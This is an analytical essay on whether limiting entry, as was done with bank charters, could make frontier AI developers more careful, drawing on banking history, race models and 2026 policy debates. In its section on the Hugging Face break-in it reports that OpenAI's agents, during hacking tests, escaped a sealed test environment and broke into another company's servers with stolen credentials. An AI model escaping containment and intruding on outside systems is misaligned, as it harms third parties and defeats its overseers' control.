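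Hellmann and colleagues argue that even if capital requirements make banks safer, a ceiling on deposit rates does so at lower cost. Depositors earn 2.4 percent in both of the last two rows, but the owners save 40 cents a year on capital under the ceiling. If capital requirements work partly by lowering deposit rates, a government could lower those rates directly.

But the bank in the last row has no capital, so the insurer would bear the losses from any ordinary run of bad loans. The model leaves out such losses by assuming that safe loans always pay. Hellmann and colleagues acknowledge that capital may be needed to protect the insurer when some careful banks fail. They also show that a ceiling and a capital requirement can work together, which is a more realistic proposal than a ceiling alone.

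### Fewer banks can still compete too hard

An entry limit also raises charter value, but Hellmann and colleagues find that it can't replace a ceiling on deposit rates. A bank that plans to gamble earns more on each extra deposit than a careful bank does, so it has more reason to bid for them. Suppose the bank in the first row of the table could attract 15 percent more deposits by paying 3.3 percent. If it stayed careful, its value would fall from $64 to about $62, so a careful bank wouldn't raise its rate. If it gambled, it would be worth about $69. Keeping new banks out doesn't remove this temptation, but a ceiling of 2.8 percent does. Careful banks would pay depositors the same rate as before.

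Hellmann and colleagues therefore suggest a ceiling on deposit rates slightly above what careful banks pay, set at a fixed margin over the yield on Treasury securities of the same maturity. Regulation Q set its ceilings as fixed percentages. After the 1973 oil shock these were below inflation, so money left in the bank lost purchasing power. A ceiling tied to Treasury yields would have risen with market rates. Regulators would still need to set it accurately, since savers leave if it is too low and banks can still gamble if it is too high. A limit on how fast banks may grow would have a similar effect, but it would also hold back banks with good lending opportunities.

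Mid-century American rules limited both the number of banks and competition between them, so the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. The rules changed at different times, which gives some idea of what each kind contributed.

| Banks | New charters | Deposit rates | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks in towns just over 6,000 people, 1880s | Harder to get | Free | Fewer than in towns just under 6,000 |
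| American banks, 1936–61 | Hard to get | Capped, though the caps had little effect | Few |
| American banks, 1962–79 | Easier to get | Capped, with more effect | Few |
| American banks, late 1980s | Easier to get | Mostly free | Many |

Chartering became easier in the early 1960s, but bank failures stayed low for almost two decades and rose only as the ceilings were disappearing. This suggests that the ceilings mattered more than the limits on charters, but interest rates, oil prices and property markets also became much more volatile in those years. Most states still limited branching through the 1970s, so many banks had few local rivals even after chartering eased. We therefore can't tell from the mid-century record what entry limits do alone. The towns of the 1880s provide better evidence of that, but their banks had no deposit insurance and far more capital.

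Ceilings on deposit interest did not stop banks from competing either. The number of bank and thrift offices almost tripled between the early 1950s and 1983, as institutions that couldn't offer higher interest offered convenience instead. Hellmann and colleagues argue that this kind of competition doesn't use up all the extra profit from the ceilings, because each additional deposit costs more to attract than the last. It may even be useful in a poor country with few branches, but much of the money is wasted in a country where almost everyone already has a bank nearby.

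### Pricing risk and closing banks early

Charging riskier banks higher deposit insurance premiums directly reduces what they gain from gambling, as in the model of Matutes and Vives. In the example, an insurer setting a fair premium would charge a gambling bank with no capital about $11 for each $100 of deposits in the years when the gamble paid off. The gamble earns only $10.20 in those years, so it would no longer be worth taking. Careful banks would pay nothing, and they wouldn't need protection from competitors.

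To charge for a gamble, the insurer must first recognise it, and risk classes are hard to define. American premiums have also been used to fill the insurance fund. Kroszner and Strahan describe how the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 introduced risk-based premiums but tied them to a target fund size of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. By the early 2000s the fund was above its target and highly rated banks paid nothing, so the safest banks paid the same as those that were merely good. A 2006 law gave the FDIC more freedom to charge for risk.

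The same 1991 act requires "prompt corrective action", which means that regulators must step in as a bank's capital falls. They generally have to put a bank into receivership within 90 days of its equity dropping to 2 percent of its assets. The owners then lose the charter while the bank still has some capital on its books, before they have nothing left to lose from gambling. Some historical evidence supports acting quickly. Kroszner and Strahan cite Mitchener's finding that, during the Great Depression, states whose supervisors could liquidate troubled banks quickly had less instability.

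Regulators can close a bank before it becomes insolvent only if its accounts recognise losses in time. If a bank reports $2 of equity for every $100 of assets, but those assets are worth 5 percent less than the accounts show, it is already insolvent by $3. Capital requirements depend on the same accounts, and banks can also avoid the requirements by moving loans off their balance sheets. Between 2004 and 2007, banks moved more than $500 billion of loans into separate funding vehicles, partly to escape the capital rules.

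Entry limits don't fix these weaknesses, because a valuable charter doesn't deter risk-taking by owners who expect regulators to let a failing bank stay open. The limits therefore add little safety when a government is unwilling to close banks. If it does close them promptly, it has less need of the limits.

Entry limits also do harm after a crisis. In *Regulation in Crisis*, Quincy and Xu (2026) find that American counties where opening a bank required more capital before the Depression lost more of their banking services during it. These capital minimums, meant to protect local banks, made failed ones expensive to replace. Most states kept the high minimums but let surviving banks open branches, and almost half of them legalised or expanded branching in 1933 alone.

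### Who wanted the limits?

People who defended entry limits often had interests other than safety. In the early nineteenth century, banks provided most of the state's revenue in Massachusetts and Delaware, and a state could collect more from banks with local monopolies. Until the early 1990s, Illinois could forbid a bank to open a branch within a certain distance of another bank's main office.

Small banks became the main defenders of these rules. *The Political Economy of Branching Restrictions and Deposit Insurance* presents evidence that both policies were introduced to help small single-office banks that couldn't compete with larger ones. Small banks rarely gave this reason in public. According to the Cato Institute, an official of the small banks' association told Congress in 1939 that branching would destroy "a banking system that is distinctively American."

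In *What Drives Deregulation?*, Kroszner and Strahan tested whether private interests could explain when states dropped their limits on bank branching. They estimated the chance that a state with limits still in place would drop them in a given year. States moved later where small banks were a larger and financially stronger part of the industry, and earlier where there were more small firms, which depend on banks for loans. Private interests explained the timing better than the public benefits of reform did. Cash machines, which spread from the early 1970s, also helped weaken the opposition. They made a nearby office less important to customers, so local protection was worth less to the banks that had it.

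According to research by Calomiris and by Rajan and Ramcharan, cited by Quincy and Xu, large farmers and small-town merchants also opposed branching because they feared that outside banks would collect local deposits and lend them elsewhere. Illinois offers unusually direct evidence of what voters wanted, because until 1938 its constitution required a referendum on every change to its banking laws. Rural voters supported higher barriers to new banks in the 1920s but opposed them in the 1930s, especially in counties where many banks had failed.

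Some supporters of entry limits in the 1920s may have sincerely wanted to make banks safer. Thousands of small banks failed in that decade, and in 1929 the state bank supervisors' association called for higher capital minimums in rural areas. A rule can protect both depositors and established banks, so it is hard to tell from a vote or a speech which purpose mattered more.

### Can a regulator protect banks without being captured by them?

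Bank owners will put less value on protection from competition if officials can easily withdraw it, and they may gamble anyway. When officials can't easily withdraw it, the reason is usually that the protected banks are strong enough to defend it. The policy therefore works best where the regulator has the least power to correct it, which is a serious problem if the limits on entry turn out to be too tight.

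Banks also lobby over capital requirements, and regulators can loosen those too, as the thrift regulator did when it cut its minimums in the early 1980s. But banks usually ask for lower capital requirements and higher barriers to entry. A regulator who gives in to them will require too little capital and keep out too many competitors, so an entry limit can last long after it has stopped making anyone safer.

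Hellmann and colleagues mention that the government could limit the favouritism by charging for licences. Suppose a charter must be worth $9 million to keep a bank careful, and opening a bank costs $4 million that the founders can't recover. With free entry, new banks will keep opening until a charter is worth only $4 million. A licence fee of $5 million raises the total cost of opening a bank to $9 million, so new banks stop opening once a charter is worth that much. The government collects the $5 million that founders would have kept if licences were limited but free, and officials don't have to choose among applicants. Banks that already have a licence would still gain from every increase in the fee, so they would have a reason to lobby for increases.

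### New American banks since 2008

Few new banks have opened in the United States since the financial crisis, although Congress has set no limit on their number. Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich counted more than 100 a year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. In 2009 the FDIC began subjecting new banks to closer supervision and higher capital requirements for seven years instead of three, and it kept that policy until 2016. But Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway, because the economy was weak and interest rates were very low.

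A shortage of new banks raises the value of existing charters only when founders who want to open a bank are kept out, as they are under an entry limit. Very low interest rates also lead to fewer new banks, but they do so by making a charter worth less, so fewer people want one. A shortage alone therefore doesn't show that existing charters are valuable.

Federal policy became more open to new banks in 2025. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved national trust bank charters for five digital-asset businesses, including Ripple and Paxos. These trust banks don't take insured deposits, so they add little to the moral hazard that deposit insurance creates. Some issue or plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a value of one dollar. Stablecoins could draw money out of bank accounts, as money market funds did in the 1970s.

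Congress limited that rivalry differently. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 lets approved companies issue stablecoins but forbids them to pay interest to holders, in effect capping the rate at zero. Bank trade groups soon asked Congress to stop crypto exchanges from paying rewards on stablecoins too.

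## Would AI developers protected from entry have something to lose?

In nineteenth-century America, it was harder to open a bank in a town of just over 6,000 people than in a slightly smaller one, and the established banks in the larger towns failed less often. A government could try the same with frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, by licensing a few and keeping everyone else out. The licensed companies would earn rents, and fear of losing their licences would discourage them from training or releasing a dangerous model.

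Fear of losing a valuable licence would probably be a weak deterrent at present. Rivals copy leading models within months, so a licence would create lasting excess profits only if it shut out foreign and freely downloadable models. OpenAI kept its business after its AI agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. Many people in the industry also expect that whichever company first builds much stronger AI will gain far more than a licence would be worth.

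### Why a licence might help

Capital requirements and risk-based insurance premiums work only if someone outside the bank can measure its risks. Nobody can do this well for AI yet. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurers have almost no data on serious AI accidents. A valuable licence would depend less on outside measurement, because a developer's own leaders would weigh the risks they knew about against the profits they might lose.

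For an AI developer, a careful year in the earlier worked example would mean testing each new model thoroughly and holding back any that failed, and the gamble would be to skip tests to reach the market sooner. Suppose a developer earns 1 a year, its licence is worth 10, and the gamble has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that makes it lose the licence. The condition derived for banks implies that the developer would stay careful unless a successful gamble earned more than about 2.1 years' profit.

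### Rivals a few months behind

A licence is worth ten years' profit only if the profit lasts. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the profits from having the best model don't last. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better one for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research, but DeepSeek let anyone copy the model, so others could use it without paying for that research.

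Copying is cheap partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. Each improvement also takes far more computing power than the last, so a slightly weaker model is much cheaper to train. Prices have fallen too. Over about eight months in 2025, OpenAI cut its best model's price for reading a million tokens (short pieces of text) from $10 to $1.25, while the model improved.

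In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) also found fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. But they saw reasons it might not last. Spending on computing power for the leading models had been tripling every year, which reduces the number of companies a market of a given size can support. Customers are slow to switch. A developer with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Korinek and Vipra compare the industry to the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

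Events since then support Goldstein and Salib on copying, but the evidence on profits is less clear. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, wrote in August 2026 that leading models lose their value within months and that free rivals are only a few months behind. Customers still pay a great deal for the leaders' products. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, although they had not grown for two months and the quarter's sales were nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. High sales do not necessarily mean rents, and the leading developers have mostly lost money because they spend so much on the next model.

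In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. They calculate that with a 5 percent profit margin, the industry would need sales of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover its planned investment within five years. They think developers will look for lasting profits in products that customers find hard to leave, such as AI "digital workers" that learn how a particular company operates.

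The threat of imitation makes a licence a much weaker deterrent to gambling. If there is a 50% chance each year that competition will end the rent for good, the licence in the example is worth 1.8 years' profit instead of 10. The gamble is then worth taking for any prize above 1.2 years' profit.

### What would a licence have to exclude?

Keeping out new American companies would not be enough to protect the leading developers from competition. Several of their closest rivals are Chinese, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies can run the large ones on their own servers, and the smaller ones fit on a laptop. A government could forbid businesses to use unlicensed models, but it could not recall the copies people already have. Its licensed developers would also still face these rivals abroad.

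A rule that covered only the most expensive training runs would protect the licensed companies for a few months at a time, until others could match their models with cheaper runs. To make the rents last, the government would have to ban unlicensed models above a certain level of capability, however little they cost to train. As costs fell, it would have to enforce the ban against more companies and universities, and eventually against hobbyists.

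A government might want some of these bans anyway. Korinek and Vipra note that releasing very capable models for anyone to download could be dangerous in itself. If so, the government could justify a ban on safety grounds alone, and the rents would be a by-product.

The licensed developers would still compete with one another, as protected banks do for deposits. A minimum price for AI would be the equivalent of a ceiling on deposit rates, and businesses throughout the economy would have to pay it. The minimum might not be necessary if the developers' products differ enough. Goldstein and Salib point out that some customers prefer one company's model for writing code and another's for mathematics, and may keep paying for both.

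### What did OpenAI lost after the break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The California broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its tests.

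A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

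The commercial cost is harder to find. In early November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that the company had first sought $1.4 trillion, and attributes the difference to investors' doubts about its growth. The investors could not have known that California would sue ten days later, but they knew about the break-in and the states' inquiries. They still valued the company at more than four times its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion.

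The episode suggests that customers and investors won't reliably punish a developer for an accident of this size, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the state. The court could still impose a large penalty. The episode doesn't show what would happen under a licensing law, because OpenAI had no licence to lose and the damage was small compared with the disasters such a law would be meant to prevent.

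That would be even more true if developers came to depend on products that customers find hard to leave. A customer that can't switch to cheaper digital workers would also struggle to replace the ones it has after an accident. So the rents most likely to survive competition are also the most likely to survive an accident, unless the government takes them away.

### Would a government close a developer it depends on?

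The bank in the worked example gambles if its owners see more than a one-in-nine chance of keeping the charter after a failure. A government would therefore have to convince developers that after a failure it would almost certainly revoke their licences. Trout observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy, which makes that threat less believable. Licensing only a few developers would make it less believable still, because closing one of four would remove a large part of the country's AI capacity.

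Regulators would also need a rule for when to act. Bank regulators can use the capital ratio, but AI safety has no comparable number. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". If OpenAI is right that every major lab has the same problem, a strict rule could require the government to close several developers at once, which it would be very reluctant to do.

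Suarez's proposal for large banks might avoid this if applied to AI. The government would take over the developer and sell it, and the shareholders would get nothing for the licence. Schneier and Sanders suggest something similar. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the United States to nationalise both companies, because the companies are "too valuable to let die", without rewarding executives or investors. The public would keep the technology and the owners would lose their stake, so the threat of that loss would still discourage risk-taking.

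A takeover would work less well for an AI developer than for a bank, because much of the developer's value is in its staff, who could leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. After a takeover, the people who had taken the risk could move to another licensed developer and lose much less than the shareholders.

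The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the public and regulators turned against all operators, not just the one responsible. The operators then set up an institute that inspects plants and puts pressure on careless members, and the federal government can revoke a licence if that pressure fails. Trout thinks a serious AI accident could damage the whole industry in the same way.

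If four developers are each worth 10 and an accident at one ruins them all, that developer bears only a quarter of the industry's loss, so it has less reason to be careful than if it bore the whole loss. But the other three would lose 30 between them, which gives them a strong reason to watch it. A small group with valuable licences would find it easier to watch one another than dozens of companies with little to lose. But the nuclear operators already had valuable businesses before the 1979 accident, and they organised themselves only after it.

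### Can developers pay for the harm they cause?

A company too poor to compensate the people it harms has the same temptation to gamble as the owners of an insured bank. Commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether a bill of that size would bankrupt the leading developers.

The bill would not bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Based on figures from mid-2025, it could plausibly have bankrupted OpenAI or Anthropic if their investors had refused to put in more money. Trout still concludes that the race for market share is a bigger cause of carelessness than a lack of money. OpenAI has also grown since mid-2025, and by November 2026 a $20 billion bill equaled about five months of its sales.

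Trout adds that the usual theory leaves out future profits and the privileges a company would lose in bankruptcy, which are much the same as charter value. A valuable licence would help a developer pay for an accident, because the developer could sell new shares to investors who wanted part of its future profits. But if the government cancelled the licence as a punishment, those shares would be worth much less, and the victims might go unpaid. The government could avoid this by selling the licence to another company and giving the victims the proceeds.

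None of this helps with a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Trout chose $20 billion because it is near the limit of what insurers can cover, but AI could do more harm than that. Experts warn of risks that include biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year, so an accident that cost 5 percent of one year's output would do $5.5 trillion of damage, more than four times OpenAI's valuation.

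Suppose that releasing a model early would earn OpenAI an extra $20 billion on average, with a 1 percent chance of such an accident. The expected harm is $55 billion. But the owners can't lose more than the $1.25 trillion their company is worth, so their expected loss is $12.5 billion and they gain by going ahead. They would make the same choice if the accident were ten times as large. No one could sue them after an accident that killed everybody.

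Stronger competition could widen this gap. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which, by 2045, four developers each have sales of $10 trillion a year but a profit of only 1 percent, or $100 billion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, each company would be worth $1 trillion. The world economy would produce $672 trillion a year, so an accident that cost 1 percent of a year's output would do damage equal to almost seven times the company's value.

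Licences could raise the profit margin to 10 percent and give each developer $10 trillion to lose, which is more than the damage. But customers would pay the four developers an extra $3.6 trillion every year, about half a percent of world output. Most of that would be a transfer to shareholders rather than a loss to society, though that is a very large transfer for a deterrent that might not work.

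### How big is the prize?

A bank's gamble usually has a limited payoff, because a property loan pays back at most what the borrower owes with interest. The table shows how much risk the developer in the example would accept for larger prizes, if its licence is worth ten years' profit.

| Prize for a successful gamble | Highest chance of ruin it would accept |
|---|---|
| 2.1 years' profit | 10% |
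| 5 years' profit | 29% |
| 10 years' profit | 47% |
| 100 years' profit | 91% |

Korinek and Vipra write that on an optimistic view of AI, the future rewards "may be astronomic". If a developer built AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, its market could be the whole economy. A company that kept 1 percent of today's world output as profit would earn $1.1 trillion a year, more than twenty times OpenAI's current sales. To deter a company from taking a 10 percent risk of ruin for one year of such profit, a licence would have to be worth about $5 trillion, four times what investors now think OpenAI is worth.

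OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation also overstates what the company would lose by gambling, because part of that valuation presumably reflects its chance of winning this prize. Suarez noticed the same problem with bank share prices.

Larger rents might not make developers more cautious. Suppose four licensed developers are each worth 10, and a breakthrough would let one of them take over the others' business. Success would make that developer worth 40, so it would accept up to a 75 percent chance of ruin. If the government doubled everyone's rents, the developer would be worth 20, or 80 if it succeeded, and it would accept the same risk.

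Narayanan and Kapur think it is highly implausible that one developer will pull so far ahead. If they are right, the prize is much smaller than these examples suggest. But developers act on what they expect to win, and Trout argues that the industry's leaders seem to believe the winner could shape the future of humanity.

Some leaders of AI developers also fear what they are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that there was a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Someone who believes that already has a far stronger reason for caution than the loss of a licence. But a leader who distrusts the other developers may take risks to build the technology before they do. Trout doubts that Altman or Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to hold even $80 billion in cash to cover accidents.

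## Would fewer AI developers mean more safety work or entrenched reckless ones?

Fewer developers would probably make a race for one large prize somewhat safer. But leading developers cut safety work mainly to stay ahead of their closest rivals, and a licensing law would leave those rivals in the race. It could also protect companies that got ahead by being careless. Rules that slow the leaders look more promising. Most of the proposals that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in November 2026 would slow them, although some would also be expensive for newcomers.

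### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

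Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. A bank with a less valuable charter has a similar reason to be careless.

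The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5. When μ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions gains twice the most it could gain from greater skill. When μ is 6, differences in skill can matter six times as much as precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 0.5 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
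| Only its own skill | 78% | 86% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

Five teams are safer than two only when skill matters most and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk of disaster more than reducing the number of teams. With μ at 0.5 and no information about skill, removing one of five teams lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 percent, while halving the enmity among all five lowers it to 60 percent.

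Today's developers are probably closest to the last row of the table, since anyone can try the models they have released. In that case the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. Keeping out a company far behind the top two would not change the leader's choice. More teams add danger in this version because one of them may turn out to be almost as good as the leader.

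The model has a single prize and no yearly profits, so it can't show whether rents would make a developer careful. It also assumes that all teams are equally averse to losing.

### Competition among a model's customers

Competition can also encourage safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The developer and the agencies can each pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

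An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. For five firms with moderately similar products, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its costs alone as it would if all five made the same cut. The firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may spend too little, because it pays for all of its safety work but gets only half the benefit if it splits the gains equally with its customers.

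But adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. Going from two firms to five cuts each firm's gain from fewer accidents by about a third, because each sells less and earns a smaller margin. In Tsoy's model, total safety investment falls as firms join the market, until there are enough customers that the developer finds it worthwhile to do all the safety training itself.

The model never varies the number of developers and leaves out catastrophic risks, so a government can't use it to decide how many developers to license. It covers only accidents that lose money for the firm using the AI. If an AI helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have been customers of the developer or of any firm using its AI.

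### What have developers done under pressure?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural experiment, links unsafe choices to falling behind, with the caveat that the effect of competitive pressure depends on context. If real developers behave this way, limiting their number would not remove the problem, because even with only four developers, one would still be behind the others.

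Many people in the field expect competition to weaken safety. One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted that market pressure would lead companies to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable. In its charter, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Amodei admits that competition led their own company to weaken a particular safety commitment.

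Most such commitments are easy to weaken. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most risk management was still voluntary.

Anthropic's recent record gives some support to the idea that success lets a developer be cautious. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. In November the company postponed training its next model until January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

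Other evidence points the opposite way. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A race model would predict this difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind, although Anthropic may also have wanted to try a short wait first.

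In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. These claims concern one company and don't cover its safety budget, so they can't establish whether profits or a lead result in more safety work. A better test would track several developers' safety spending as their profits and leads changed.

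### How licences could protect the reckless

A government that licensed the leading developers would be choosing them partly for their speed. Suppose three developers have skill levels of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7, and choose safety levels of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts safety from skill, so the developers score 2.1, 2.4 and 2.5. If the government licenses the two with the highest scores, it shuts out the most skilled and most careful developer.

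This wouldn't happen if developers differed only in skill. When teams in the model know only their own skill, the most skilled are also the most careful, because they can take precautions and still win. The danger comes from developers that care less than others about a disaster, or more about losing.

The government could instead license any developer that met a safety standard. But it would then have to measure safety from outside, and valuable licences were attractive because that is hard to do.

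The licensed developers also wouldn't have to spend their rents on safety. While they were still racing one another, they might prefer to spend the money on more computing power. High profits would also help them raise money for larger training runs, much as UBS's profits supported its purchases of credit derivatives. A developer whose licence brought in $10 billion a year would have a reason to spend heavily on lobbying to keep it, as small American banks lobbied to keep limits on branching.

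Fewer people would be able to notice the developers' mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. A strict licensing law would leave fewer companies able to make such checks and fewer places for a worried employee to go.

Competition for staff may even improve safety. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, works only if several companies compete for the same people. He concedes that it works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain because he thinks safety practices at the top of the industry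 are still badly inadequate.

### Are four developers easier to supervise than twenty?

A regulator with 40 skilled inspectors could send ten to each of four developers, but only two to each of twenty. Agreements are also easier to keep in a small group. If each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent for four developers and 36 percent for twenty. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that a single company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

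A small group reached a rough agreement in 2026. On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But by early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement".

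Antitrust law may be one obstacle to a firmer agreement. Developers could agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold, but competitors who agree to produce less look like a cartel. Felstead argues that fear of prosecution may discourage useful cooperation even when a court would allow it, and proposes new laws or official guidance on what is permitted. Legally permitting specific safety agreements would make cooperation easier without limiting entry.

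The four developers also reached their September agreement without a law limiting their number. Few companies can train the most capable models anyway, and a regulator could concentrate its inspectors on those few instead of assigning ten to each of twenty startups that are years behind. The case for an entry limit is therefore strongest if cheaper training lets many more companies build the most capable models.

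An American limit on entry would not apply to Chinese developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the most important agreement is one between the two countries, and excluding American startups would do little to help reach it.

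### Which of the 2026 proposals would keep newcomers out?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's five-principle November plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he said the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. Some critics on the left share his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

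One way to judge a proposal is to ask whether it would still affect existing developers if no new company ever entered the industry. A waiting period would slow Anthropic and OpenAI, but a cap on the number of licences would make no difference to them. The table applies this test to the five principles and, for comparison, to a licence cap, which is not one of them.

| Measure | Would it slow the leading developers? | Would it keep newcomers out? |
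|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and public reports of serious incidents | Slightly | Only through cost |
| Outside testing, with government power to block a model | Yes, if a model fails | Through cost, or if officials favour established companies |
| Independent evaluators inside each company | Only if they find problems | Only through cost |
| A 60–90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Yes | No, and it might help them catch up |
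| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Yes | Possibly, if existing developers get the whole allowance |
| A cap on the number of licences | No | Yes |

The waiting period is the clearest restraint on the leaders. A developer that has to wait 60 days anyway would also lose no time by testing its model during those days. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger tends to fall when a team gains less by skipping precautions.

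The delay would be modest. Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone full automation by about two weeks if the company continued it, and its delay in training the next model would postpone it by only two or three days. These estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

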